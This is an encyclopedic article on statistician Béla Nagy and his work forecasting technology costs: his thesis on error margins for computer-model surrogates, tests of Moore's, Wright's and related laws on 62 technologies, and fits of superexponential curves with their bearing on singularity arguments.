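# Béla Nagy and the statistical laws of technological progress

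## Nagy's training and his years at the Santa Fe Institute

Béla Nagy is a statistician who, as a postdoctoral fellow at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, studied whether technological progress is regular enough to forecast. He is known mainly for two papers written with Farmer and other colleagues. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) showed that data storage, bandwidth and computing speed had improved faster than exponentially, with doubling times that shrank over the decades. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) tested six proposed formulas for the cost of a technology on 62 historical cases and found that most of them forecast about equally well.

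Forecasts of technology costs matter to anyone who has to invest in a technology before it is cheap. Estimates of what it will cost to limit climate change, for instance, depend heavily on assumptions about future progress in energy technology. Engineers and economists had been proposing rules for how costs fall since the 1930s, but according to Nagy and his co-authors, nobody had compared the rules rigorously. Nagy had already trained in a related problem, how to measure the likely error of a prediction.

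### The doctorate: error margins for slow simulations

Nagy has bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science, according to a biography on his co-author Jessika Trancik's MIT site. He earned his doctorate in statistics at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. The UBC Department of Statistics dates the degree to 2008 and lists his next position as postdoctoral fellow at the Santa Fe Institute.

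His thesis, *Valid estimation and prediction inference in analysis of a computer model* (2008), concerns deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same inputs, that simulate physical systems. A single run can take so long that nobody can try every combination of inputs, so statisticians run the program at a limited number of well-chosen settings and fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, that predicts the output everywhere else. The user of a surrogate needs to know how far off it might be. Statisticians call an error margin valid if a 95 per cent interval contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

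Nagy had worked on this problem the year before with two UBC colleagues, Jason Loeppky and William Welch. In *Fast Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Process Models* (2007), they used a Gaussian process as the surrogate. The statistician treats the program's unknown output as one draw from a family of random functions, in which nearby settings give similar outputs and distant settings give nearly unrelated ones. For a program with one input, the correlation between the outputs at settings *w* and *x* is exp(−θ(*w* − *x*)²), where θ controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. If θ is 2, the correlation is 0.98 for settings a tenth of a unit apart and 0.14 for settings one unit apart. Standard formulas use these correlations and the completed runs to predict the output at any new setting, with an error margin that widens with distance from the runs.

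Nobody knows θ, so the usual shortcut is to estimate it from the runs and plug the estimate into the formulas as if it were the true value. This ignores the uncertainty in the estimate, so the error margins come out too small. Full Bayesian methods account for that uncertainty, but they usually rely on long random simulations that are slow, need expert tuning and have no definitive test of whether they have run long enough.

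Nagy and his colleagues proposed a compromise. They found the best estimate of θ, as the shortcut does, and then measured how sharply the fit to the data worsened on either side of it. The more sharply it worsens, the more precisely the runs determine θ. They used this curvature to build a normal distribution of plausible values for the logarithm of θ, where the approximation is better than for θ itself. They then drew values from it at random and made a prediction with each. The error variance they reported was the average variance of those predictions plus the variance between them, which the shortcut leaves out.

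They tested this on artificial functions, typically 1,000 for each set-up, and counted how often the true value fell inside the stated interval. With one input and ten runs, none of the methods reached the nominal 99 per cent coverage, though the Bayesian ones came closer. With ten inputs, the Bayesian methods gave almost perfect coverage in seven of nine set-ups. The test favoured the method because the artificial functions came from the family it assumes. The results show that the method can handle an unknown θ. The three statisticians put the question of whether a real simulation behaves like a Gaussian process outside the scope of their work.

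They took the method to a workshop on statistics for numerical models in May 2007. Their abstract, *Fast Bayesian estimation of prediction uncertainty in analysis of a computer experiment*, lists Welch as the presenter. The slides, *Prediction Uncertainty in Analysis of a Computer Experiment* (2007), use a simulation of Arctic sea ice that Welch had helped to analyse in 1994. It had 13 inputs, including snowfall, the reflectivity of snow and ice, heat from the ocean and the drag of air and water. The four outputs were the mass, area and velocity of the ice and the range over which its area varied. Testing every combination of one high and one low value for each input would have taken 8,192 runs. The researchers had attempted 191, of which 157 worked.

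Nagy and his two colleagues also used the sea-ice data to check the error margins. They held back a tenth of the runs at a time, predicted them from the rest and divided each error by the shortcut formula's margin for it. The results should follow a standard bell curve if the margins are right. They used the output for the range of ice area to illustrate the problem with the shortcut's margins, and concluded that even the Bayesian method that needed the least computation performed better than the shortcut.

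Nagy's work on technology also treats nearby errors as correlated. If a product costs more than its long-run trend this year, it will probably do so next year too, and an analyst who counts the two years as independent evidence will be overconfident. In the 2011 paper, Nagy and colleagues assumed that the correlation between two deviations from the trend decays exponentially with the years between them, and the 2013 paper treats forecasting errors similarly. The mathematics is related to that of his UBC thesis, but there the correlated process represented the unknown function itself, while in the later papers it represents what is left over after fitting a trend. Neither paper cites the thesis, so the link is only one of technique.

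### The Santa Fe project and its people

The Santa Fe Institute is an independent research centre for the study of complex systems. The exact date of Nagy's arrival there is not public. The earliest dated record of his work on technology is a lecture on 25 June 2009, in which J. Doyne Farmer presented early results as joint work with Nagy and Trancik. The slides for Farmer (2009), *Patterns of technological evolution*, show that the group was already comparing most of the formulas it would test in 2013. Also in 2009, a conference announcement in The Kurzweil Library, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, listed Nagy as a postdoctoral fellow at the institute.

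The 2011 paper first appeared as a Santa Fe Institute working paper, whose number, 10-11-030, points to November 2010. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales gave the institute as their affiliation in *The singularity as a phase transition* on 31 March 2011, and the manuscript of the 2011 paper, dated 22 April, includes an institute e-mail address for Nagy. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the paper that autumn. The 2013 paper, submitted on 6 June 2012 and published on 28 February 2013, still listed Santa Fe as his affiliation, as did the MIT News article *How to predict the progress of technology* in March 2013.

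The fellowship therefore began in 2008 or the first half of 2009. Its end is harder to date because journals often list where authors did the work, even if they have since moved. For example, the 2013 paper lists Farmer only at Santa Fe, while MIT News also listed him at the University of Oxford.

Farmer was a professor at the institute when the project began, and Trancik was a postdoctoral fellow like Nagy, according to the programme of the Santa Fe Institute's *Science Board Symposium April 09*. Trancik later became an assistant professor of engineering systems at MIT. Nagy and colleagues report that, for the 2013 paper, Trancik and Farmer developed the idea, Nagy designed the tests with them, carried them out himself and shared in the writing, and Quan Bui, of St. John's College in Santa Fe, analysed the data. Nagy was first and corresponding author of the 2011 paper, and John Paul Gonzales,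 also at the institute, was a co-author. Bui appears there only in the acknowledgements, for correcting some mistakes.

The US National Science Foundation funded the research under grant 0738187, part of its programme on the science of science and innovation policy. The aircraft maker Boeing, which had a commercial interest in technology forecasts, also contributed. The 2013 paper lists its funders and includes a statement that they had no part in designing the study, analysing the data or deciding to publish.

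### Moore's law and Wright's law

Much of the project depended on two rules. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Researchers have since generalised Moore's law into the hypothesis that the unit cost of any technology falls exponentially with time, at a rate particular to that technology. The formula is cost = *B*·exp(−*mt*), where *t* is the time in years, *m* the rate of decline and *B* a constant. A device that costs $100 today and gets 10 per cent cheaper every year will cost $90 next year and about $48 after seven years, regardless of how many are made.

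Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, based on the costs of building aeroplanes. Wright's law is the hypothesis that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production: cost = *B*·*x*^(−*w*), where *x* is the total number of units ever made. Every doubling of *x* then cuts the cost by the same percentage. If the cut is 20 per cent and the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth will cost $80 and the four-thousandth $64, however long that takes. The usual explanation is learning by doing, with cumulative production as a proxy for the effort people have put into improving the product.

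Wright's law and Moore's law can be hard to tell apart. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year, which is the steady decline that Moore's law describes. This is Sahal's relation, after Devendra Sahal, who pointed out in 1979 that exponentially falling cost and exponentially growing production together produce Wright's law.

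They come apart when production changes pace. Nagy and colleagues gave the example of solar panels, whose production was then doubling roughly every three years. Suppose that governments subsidise panels until the total doubles every eighteen months, and keep the 20 per cent figure for illustration. Under Wright's law a $100 panel would cost about $17 after twelve years, where the old pace would have brought it to $41. Under Moore's law it would cost $41 either way. A government that believes Wright's law has a reason to buy panels early, while they are still expensive, because its purchases help to make them cheap. A believer in Moore's law would do better to wait. (A good fit to Wright's curve does not settle the matter by itself, since falling prices also lead people to buy more.)

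Even if Wright's law holds, a forecast depends on how much each doubling of production cuts costs. In the 2009 lecture Farmer showed an estimate of the investment that a new energy technology would need before it could compete with a source such as coal. The estimate was about $30 billion if each doubling cut costs by 25 per cent, and $300 billion if it cut them by 15 per cent. He also showed two fits to data on solar panels, which put the cut at 26 and 17 per cent.

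### The Performance Curve Database

Answering such questions requires long records of both cost and production, which are scarce. The group gathered them from research articles, government reports, market studies and other published sources, and put them online as the Performance Curve Database. Visitors could download the figures as spreadsheet files, read them as tables or plot them in a web browser. The database also included the series on information technology that two other researchers, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, had compiled and that the 2011 paper used.

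The data set grew quickly. In June 2009 Farmer presented 17 series, from transistors and hard disks to ethanol, wind turbines and gas pipelines. On those series, a formula combining Wright's law with economies of scale did slightly better than Wright's law alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2013 paper used 62 series, each between 10 and 39 years long, covering chemicals, hardware, energy and other products, including beer. To qualify, a technology needed at least ten consecutive years of figures for both price (or cost) and production, and a unit that did the same job at the end of the period as at the start.

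Nagy and colleagues used every series that met these conditions. They acknowledged that the data almost certainly contain significant measurement errors, but hoped that across many independent series the errors would be random and not biased in one direction. That is a reasonable hope for measurement errors, but using many series helps less with selection bias, because a technology that failed early is unlikely to have left ten unbroken years of price and output data.

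It is unclear whether the database's own site is still online, but much of its content has survived elsewhere. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* draws mostly on the database, with additions on solar panels, nuclear power and DNA sequencing, and credits a later study, Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). However, those series cover only costs, and testing Wright's law also requires production figures.

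### The Oxford seminar and later positions

Nagy presented the database and its lessons in a seminar at the Oxford Martin School, a research centre of the University of Oxford. The school's undated notice places him at Santa Fe. In his abstract, Nagy argued that the patterns could guide decisions in business and government, and mentioned semiconductors, aviation and renewable energy as fields where plans depend on good forecasts. He also wrote that all the technologies studied so far "fit neatly into a unified framework", which he called Sahal's law and thought could reconcile Moore's law with Wright's. He and his co-authors were more guarded in the 2013 paper, where they reported that the fit of cost and production to exponential curves ranged from very good to rather poor.

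MIT describes the fellowship in the past tense, but neither MIT nor UBC names any position that Nagy held after Santa Fe. His name is common in Hungary, so a later profile or paper under it may well belong to someone else.

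## Testing six laws of progress on 62 technologies

A formula can fit past costs well and still forecast badly, particularly if it has several adjustable constants. In the 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues therefore judged six formulas by how well each predicted costs in years left out of the fitting. They measured progress in all 62 technologies by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They acknowledged that this measure is crude, since a transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from the separate component of earlier decades. A crude measure should only make forecasting harder, so they found it surprising that common patterns appeared anyway.

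### The six formulas

Moore's law relates cost to time, and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. The third formula, lagged Wright, uses cumulative production only up to the end of the previous year. The fourth comes from C. Goddard, who argued in 1982 that costs fall purely through economies of scale, so they depend on an industry's annual production rather than its cumulative production. The fifth, from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's 2000 study of a large chemical producer, combines Wright's and Goddard's ideas. The sixth, from the economist William Nordhaus, combines Wright's and Moore's.

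| Formula | Cost depends on | Equation for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | time | *B*·exp(−*mt*) |
| Wright | cumulative production | *B*·*x*^(−*w*) |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production to the previous year | *B*·(*x* − *q*)^(−*w*) |
| Goddard | annual production | *B*·*q*^(−*s*) |
| Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen | annual production and earlier cumulative production | *B*·*q*^(−*s*)·(*x* − *q*)^(−*w*) |
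| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | *B*·exp(−*mt*)·*x*^(−*w*) |

Here *t* is time in years, *q* is the year's production and *x* is all production up to and including that year. The other letters are constants that differ between technologies.

### Hindcasting

Nagy used hindcasting, which meant applying each formula to data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. With a series running from 1970 to 1990, for example, he would fit the formula to the data up to 1980 and forecast the later years, then repeat the process from 1981. He scored each forecast by the logarithm of the actual cost divided by the forecast cost. In base 10, a forecast of half or double the actual cost misses by 0.30.

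The test slightly favored the formulas that use production. A forecast from Moore's law needs only a date, but one from Wright's or Goddard's law needs the production figure for the target year. The hindcasts used the actual figure, but a real forecaster would have to predict it, which would add error.

Nordhaus's formula dropped out at this stage. It fitted the known years well but gave large and erratic errors on later ones, the usual sign of overfitting. For example, suppose cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.30 a year. Time alone could explain the fall (*m* = 0.10, *w* = 0), and so could production alone (*m* = 0, *w* = 0.33). It could also be that costs tend to rise over time but a strong production effect more than offsets the rise (*m* = −0.10, *w* = 0.67). All three versions fit the past equally well, so small irregularities in the data determine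 which one the analyst gets. Their forecasts diverge as soon as production growth changes.

### How large the errors were

The other five formulas produced 37,745 errors, an average of 7,549 each. Comparing them was awkward because long-range forecasts miss by more than short-range ones, and forecasts for the same technology tend to miss together. Nagy and colleagues tried many statistical models and found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows roughly in a straight line:

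√|error| = *α* + *βh*

where *h* is the number of years ahead. Each formula has its own *α* and *β*, and each technology shifts the line up or down and tilts it. Fitting a separate line to every combination of formula and technology would have taken 620 parameters. Nagy and colleagues instead treated the technologies' shifts and tilts as random draws from a single distribution, which reduced the number to 16.

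The five lines lay close together, with *α* between 0.16 and 0.19 and *β* between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper's abstract gives the typical growth rate as 2.5 per cent per year. This refers to the yearly increase of about 0.025 in the square root of the logarithmic error, not to the growth of the forecasting error itself. For a ten-year forecast the square root is 0.17 + 0.025 × 10 = 0.42. Squaring this gives 0.18, and 10 to the power 0.18 is about 1.5, so a typical ten-year forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The same calculation gives an error of 9 per cent after one year and a factor of 2.8 after twenty, compared with a factor of 1.6 after twenty years if the error itself compounded at 2.5 per cent a year.

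Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The errors under Moore's law grew slightly faster, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula was significantly worse than all the others at short horizons. The Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen formula did worse at long ones, probably because its extra constant made it prone to overfitting.

Goddard's poor start suggests that cumulative production carries information that annual production lacks, as one would expect if people learn by making things. But his formula was not far behind, so economies of scale probably matter too. Falling output is the best test for separating the two effects, because a factory that halves its output keeps its experience but loses its economies of scale. Nagy and colleagues noted that output rarely fell much in their 62 series, so the data are not well suited to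 this test.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. With an average starting error, a ten-year forecast would be off by about 14 per cent for a technology at the favourable end of the range of slopes, and by a factor of about 2.1 for one at the other end. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### Starting from the latest cost

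Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through the known costs and extended it to forecast later ones. If the latest cost is well above the line, the forecast begins with a sudden drop. They knew they could start from the latest cost instead, but kept the line because earlier researchers had presented the laws that way and because it gave more stable errors.

Farmer and François Lafond, of the University of Oxford, made the other choice in *How predictable is technological progress?* They restated Moore's law as a random walk, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For each forecast they calculated the average yearly change over six years of data and extended it from the latest cost. They made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. On average these forecasts were more accurate than those from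 the trend line, especially at short range.

It also let them calculate in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from *n* yearly changes, the expected squared error in the natural logarithm of cost after *h* years is *K*²(*h* + *h*²/*n*). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated trend. A further correction is needed when *n* is small, because *K* is then uncertain too. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, so Farmer and Lafond allowed each year's shock to carry over partly into the next. With one value for this carry-over, chosen to match the errors, the theory agreed with the results at every horizon up to 20 years. Progress tended to be a little slower than forecast at the longest horizons,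 where fewer technologies had enough data to test.

### Why Wright's and Moore's laws almost tie

Sahal's relation explains why Wright's and Moore's laws forecast about equally well. Suppose that cost follows Moore's law, *B*·exp(−*mt*), and that cumulative production grows exponentially as *x* = *A*·exp(*gt*). The second equation gives *t* = ln(*x*/*A*)/*g*. Putting this into the first gives cost = *B*·(*x*/*A*)^(−*m*/*g*), which is Wright's law with

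*w* = *m*/*g*.

If *m* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.30, then *w* is 0.33 and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 21 per cent. If *g* then rises to 0.60, *m* doubles to 0.20 under Wright's law and stays at 0.10 under Moore's.

Nagy and colleagues estimated *w*, *m* and *g* separately for each technology and found that *w* was close to *m*/*g* across the data set. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the exercise in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), using year-to-year changes in 51 technologies. Some of their estimates are below.

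| Technology | *m* | *g* | *m*/*g* | *w*, estimated directly | Cost cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

The match is poorest for wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew unevenly. Cumulative production usually grows much more smoothly than annual output, because each year adds only a modest amount to the total. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of the growth rate was 0.26 for annual production and 0.04 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows exponentially at a steady rate, its effect is hard to distinguish from that of time, so Wright's law has little chance to do better than Moore's.

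Lafond and colleagues also compared the two laws' forecasts and found Wright's only slightly better, although they too gave it the true production figures. Alberth had found Wright's law vastly superior in 2008, but Lafond's results were closer to Nagy's, as one might expect given their very similar data and methods. Nagy and colleagues had already concluded that telling the laws apart would require more examples of production that does not grow exponentially than their database contained.

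### Does production cause the savings?

Sahal's relation also makes it harder to justify subsidies with Wright's law. If costs fell for reasons unrelated to production while production grew steadily, the data would still fit Wright's law well. Nordhaus raised this objection, which Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) summarise in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* as a fundamental statistical problem in separating learning from progress that comes from elsewhere. They also cite evidence that progress does not simply follow effort, since technology in some fields kept improving exponentially even though the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This is only indirect evidence against Wright's law, because patents measure invention, not production.

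A better test needs production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), by Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer, uses American military production during the Second World War, when the government bought weapons because it was at war, not because they had become cheaper. Production rose and then fell, which allowed precise estimates of the separate effects of experience and time, according to a seminar abstract from INET Oxford, the economics institute where Lafond and Farmer work. The two effects were about equally important.

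This is the best evidence so far that production cuts costs, and it suggests that Wright's and Moore's laws are each about half right. With an equal split, doubling the growth of production in the example above would raise *m* from 0.10 to 0.15, whereas Wright's law gives 0.20 and Moore's gives 0.10. The split may well be different for solar panels or computer chips, which companies develop over decades and sell in ordinary markets.

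### Technologies that do not improve

Nagy and colleagues did not require a technology to have improved to include it in their database. But as Lafond and colleagues point out, the database comes from experience curves in the published literature and is not a representative sample of products, which limits how far the results generalize.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, maize and nuclear power, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they based the choice on each technology's full record, including the years they then forecast. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which technologies would pass. Farmer and Lafond found that the results barely changed when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random. The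 results therefore did not depend on a few cases, but this check cannot correct for the kinds of technology that were missing from the start.

The kinds of technology missing from the 2013 data may be the majority. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. They therefore use Wright's law only for technologies with a record of falling costs, and for coal, oil and gas they use a model in which prices drift back towards an average. It seems right to make a similar distinction when using the 2013 results, which are good evidence about technologies that are already getting cheaper but little evidence about whether a new one will start to.

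### The solar forecast

Nagy and colleagues also forecast the future cost of solar power by applying Moore's law to its cost from 1977 to 2009. They projected that electricity from home-sized systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Neither figure includes storage. The ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits, so the true cost could easily fall outside them. The 2020 range is a factor of two in each direction, compared with about 1.6 for a typical technology over the same period, so solar power had been harder to predict than average.

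They put the cost of electricity from coal, the cheapest alternative, at about 5 cents at the power plant. Large solar installations typically produced electricity at about two-thirds the cost of home systems, so the forecast implied that large installations would reach 4 cents by 2020 and undercut coal.

The forecast fall from 6 cents to 2 cents in a decade works out to about 10 per cent a year. Way and colleagues report that the investment cost of solar systems fell by 15 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, which supports the direction of the forecast and suggests that, if anything, it underestimated the pace. This does not establish that homes were getting solar electricity for 6 cents in 2020, because the cost per kilowatt-hour also depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs. A developer in Dubai won a contract at 6 cents as early as 2014, but that was a record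 low at the time and the bid was for a power plant.

The forecasts that governments were using did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar investment costs for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. Many such models set a minimum cost, and real costs had repeatedly fallen below it. A published forecast from 2010 that used plain Wright's law was far more accurate than any of these models.

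Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law with random shocks, which earlier researchers had tested on about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. When Way's team applied it to past data on solar power, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell inside the 95 per cent intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen, were less accurate because the record was short and volatile. The team concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels, even without counting the climate damage avoided. They chose Wright's law partly because it seems natural that more effort brings more progress, but they reached similar conclusions with Moore's law.

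The choice between the laws will matter more as these technologies mature. Production usually follows an S-curve, growing exponentially for decades and then levelling off as the market fills up. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more slowly too, while under Moore's law they keep falling at the same rate. Anyone using Wright's law therefore needs a good forecast of production, and researchers at Oxford are now working on this problem. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025) reviews a decade of the institute's work on cost forecasts and proposes further research. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), a doctoral thesis that Lafond and Farmer helped to supervise, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves and develops a Bayesian method for forecasting with these curves.

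## Faster-than-exponential progress and the singularity argument

The longest of the 62 series in the 2013 paper covers 39 years, too short to show whether a technology's rate of improvement changes over generations. In the 2011 paper, Nagy and colleagues studied information technology over much longer periods and found that its doubling times had been shrinking.

Their data came from Koh and Magee, who had measured what a technology does instead of following a single product, so they could combine successive devices into one series. Storage runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and computing runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Bandwidth covers single, coaxial and optical cables. They measured each of the three functions with and without regard to cost, producing six series, five of which go back to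 the nineteenth century.

Nagy and colleagues kept only the data points for record-setting devices, those that outperformed everything before them. The historical data have many gaps, and a series of records needs figures only for the best device at each time.

### A curve that can bend

Koh and Magee had assumed that all six trends were exponential, so they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of performance. When Nagy and colleagues checked what those lines left unexplained, they found that the trends were not straight and that neighbouring observations were not independent. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

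*y* = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is the year, *α* and *β* are constants, and *λ* sets the shape. As *λ* approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential, exp(*α* + *βt*). Growth is superexponential when *λ* is negative and slower than exponential when it is positive.

They gave the deviations from the trend in years *t* and *t*′ a correlation of exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/*ρ*), where *ρ* measures how long a deviation lasts. If *ρ* is ten years, deviations five years apart have a correlation of 0.61.

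On this curve, performance *y* grows at a rate of *βy*^(1 − *λ*) per year. When *λ* is zero, growth is proportional to current performance, so the percentage gained each year is constant. When *λ* is negative, the percentage growth rate rises as performance improves. The doubling time then shrinks by |*λ*| ln 2 years every year, and each doubling takes 2^*λ* times as long as the one before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *λ* is −0.1 and the current doubling time is two years. The doubling time then falls by about 25 days a year, and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so the curve reaches infinity in about 29 years. In general, the curve reaches infinity at time −(*α* + 1/*λ*)/*β*, which is called its finite-time singularity.

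Nagy and colleagues found that *λ* was significantly below zero in all six series, so they could reject the exponential in favour of the superexponential curve, which they called hyperbolic.

### Three curves that fit about equally well

Other curves also bend upwards, so rejecting the exponential does not establish that the hyperbola is right. Nagy and colleagues tried two more. The double exponential, favoured by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. The other curve joins two exponentials at a break, after which growth continues at a new constant rate.

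| Curve | Doubling time | Reaches infinity at a finite date? | Constants to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | stays the same | no | 4 |
| Hyperbola | shrinks by a fixed number of days a year | yes | 5 |
| Double exponential | shrinks by a fixed percentage a year | no | 5 |
| Two-piece exponential | changes once | no | 6 |

To guard against overfitting, they used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises each extra constant. It equals *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of constants, *n* the number of data points and *L* the likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the data. Lower scores are better. With 30 data points, for example, each extra constant adds 3.4 to the score, so including it improves the score only if the better fit lowers −2 ln *L* by more than 3.4.

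The two-piece exponential outperformed the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola outperformed the double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to rank the three models. A separate test rejected the simple exponential in favour of the two-piece version in every series. Such tests can exaggerate the evidence for a break when the analyst uses the same data to choose the date of the break, but the case against the simple exponential does not depend on this test.

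Some historical evidence supports breaks in the trend. Nordhaus had found a major one in computing speed around the Second World War, and Jim Gray divided computing into three periods in *What Next?* (1999). Performance for the price doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this approach because an analyst who chooses the segments can support almost any account of the data. They used the fitting procedure to locate the break, but expected the resulting curve to forecast poorly, since an analyst who allows one change of trend cannot know when the next will come.

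They also calculated a singularity date for each series, but the standard errors were much too large for the dates to be meaningful. Hyperbolic fits have this problem in other fields too. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) illustrates how much the date depends on the last observation. Someone fitting such a curve in Charlemagne's time would have expected a singularity in 300 years, and someone in Napoleon's time in 30.

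### Why progress might follow such a curve

In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derived their curve from a simple model of invention, in which an innovation needs many components and arrives only when the last is ready. If the components are finished at random and largely independent dates, the date of the last one approximately follows an extreme-value distribution, whatever the details of the individual components. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the innovation has arrived by year *t*.

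To link this probability to cost, Nagy and colleagues assumed that cost depends only on *F*, falls as *F* rises, is never negative and adds up across independent technologies. The only function with these properties, apart from a change of units, is −ln *F*. An innovation with a 50 per cent chance of having arrived would cost 0.69 units, and one with a 99 per cent chance would cost 0.01. Performance is the inverse of cost, and for an extreme-value distribution it follows exactly the curve they had fitted.

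If *λ* is below zero, the distribution has a latest possible date, by which all the components are certain to be ready. At that date, cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite. If *λ* is zero or above, there is no such date. The mechanism can therefore produce exponential or slower growth as well as a singularity, and the sign of *λ* has to be estimated from the data. There also seems to be little economic justification for assuming that cost measures how surprising an innovation's timing is. The appendix offers a possible reason for using this family of curves, but little reason to expect a singularity.

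### The case for taking a singularity seriously

Nagy made his clearest public statement on the technological singularity in *The singularity as a phase transition*, the extended abstract of March 2011. In it, Nagy and colleagues argued that finite-time singularities in technology are "possible, plausible, and should be taken seriously". They read a hyperbolic trend as a warning that the trend cannot last and that a change of regime will come before the curve reaches its asymptote, so they did not expect any technology to become infinitely good. They compared this change to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and to the idea of a technological singularity as a wall beyond which nobody can predict.

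Nagy and his colleagues thought that influential writers had dismissed curves that reach infinity in finite time because they took the infinity literally. They cited Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the future of artificial intelligence. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil had shown that knowledge reaches infinity in finite time if it grows in proportion to its current level raised to a power greater than one. Nagy's hyperbola belongs to this family, with the power equal to 1 − *λ*. Kurzweil rejected the result because finite matter and energy could hardly support infinite knowledge. Yudkowsky had reacted with similar disbelief to a question after a talk in 2007.

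The criticism is partly fair. An exponential extended far enough also exceeds every physical limit, and Kurzweil did not reject exponentials for that reason. A hyperbola must fail at some point because it reaches infinity, but it may still describe the past well. But Nagy and colleagues went too far when they wrote that this kind of modelling had made virtually no inroads among people who think about a technological singularity. Francis Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) had already linked hyperbolic growth to such a singularity, and described two centuries of progress in transmission speeds as superexponential and possibly hyperbolic.

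A bigger difficulty is that a two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series. The abstract mentions that the hyperbola usually fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential, but leaves out the two-piece exponential. If the two-piece curve is right, information technology has already shifted from one exponential growth rate to another, and the data show no sign that another shift is due.

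The hyperbola and the double exponential are hard to tell apart because small differences in how growth speed depends on the current level decide whether there is a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a table of such cases. If a quantity *A* grows at a speed of *A* log *A*, it follows a double exponential and stays finite at every date. If the speed is *A*^1.001, it reaches infinity in finite time. Even a less extreme pair is hard to distinguish. If performance rises from a thousand units to a billion, the percentage growth rate becomes 4 times as high under a hyperbola with *λ* at −0.1 and 3 times as high under *A* log *A*. Historical records with gaps and measurement errors are unlikely to show which is correct.

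The weakest part of the claim is the inference that the fitted trend could have a finite-time singularity. The warning about sustainability is sound, but it does not depend on the hyperbola, because all four curves eventually run into physical limits. The hyperbola would add a deadline, but the dates are too uncertain to provide one. A change of regime could also simply be a slowdown, which is far from what most people mean by a technological singularity.

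### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

Nagy and colleagues illustrated their argument with a population forecast. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering more than two thousand years. The formula reached infinity in 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, according to the *Science* article quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Von Foerster chose Friday 13 November 2026, which was also his birthday.

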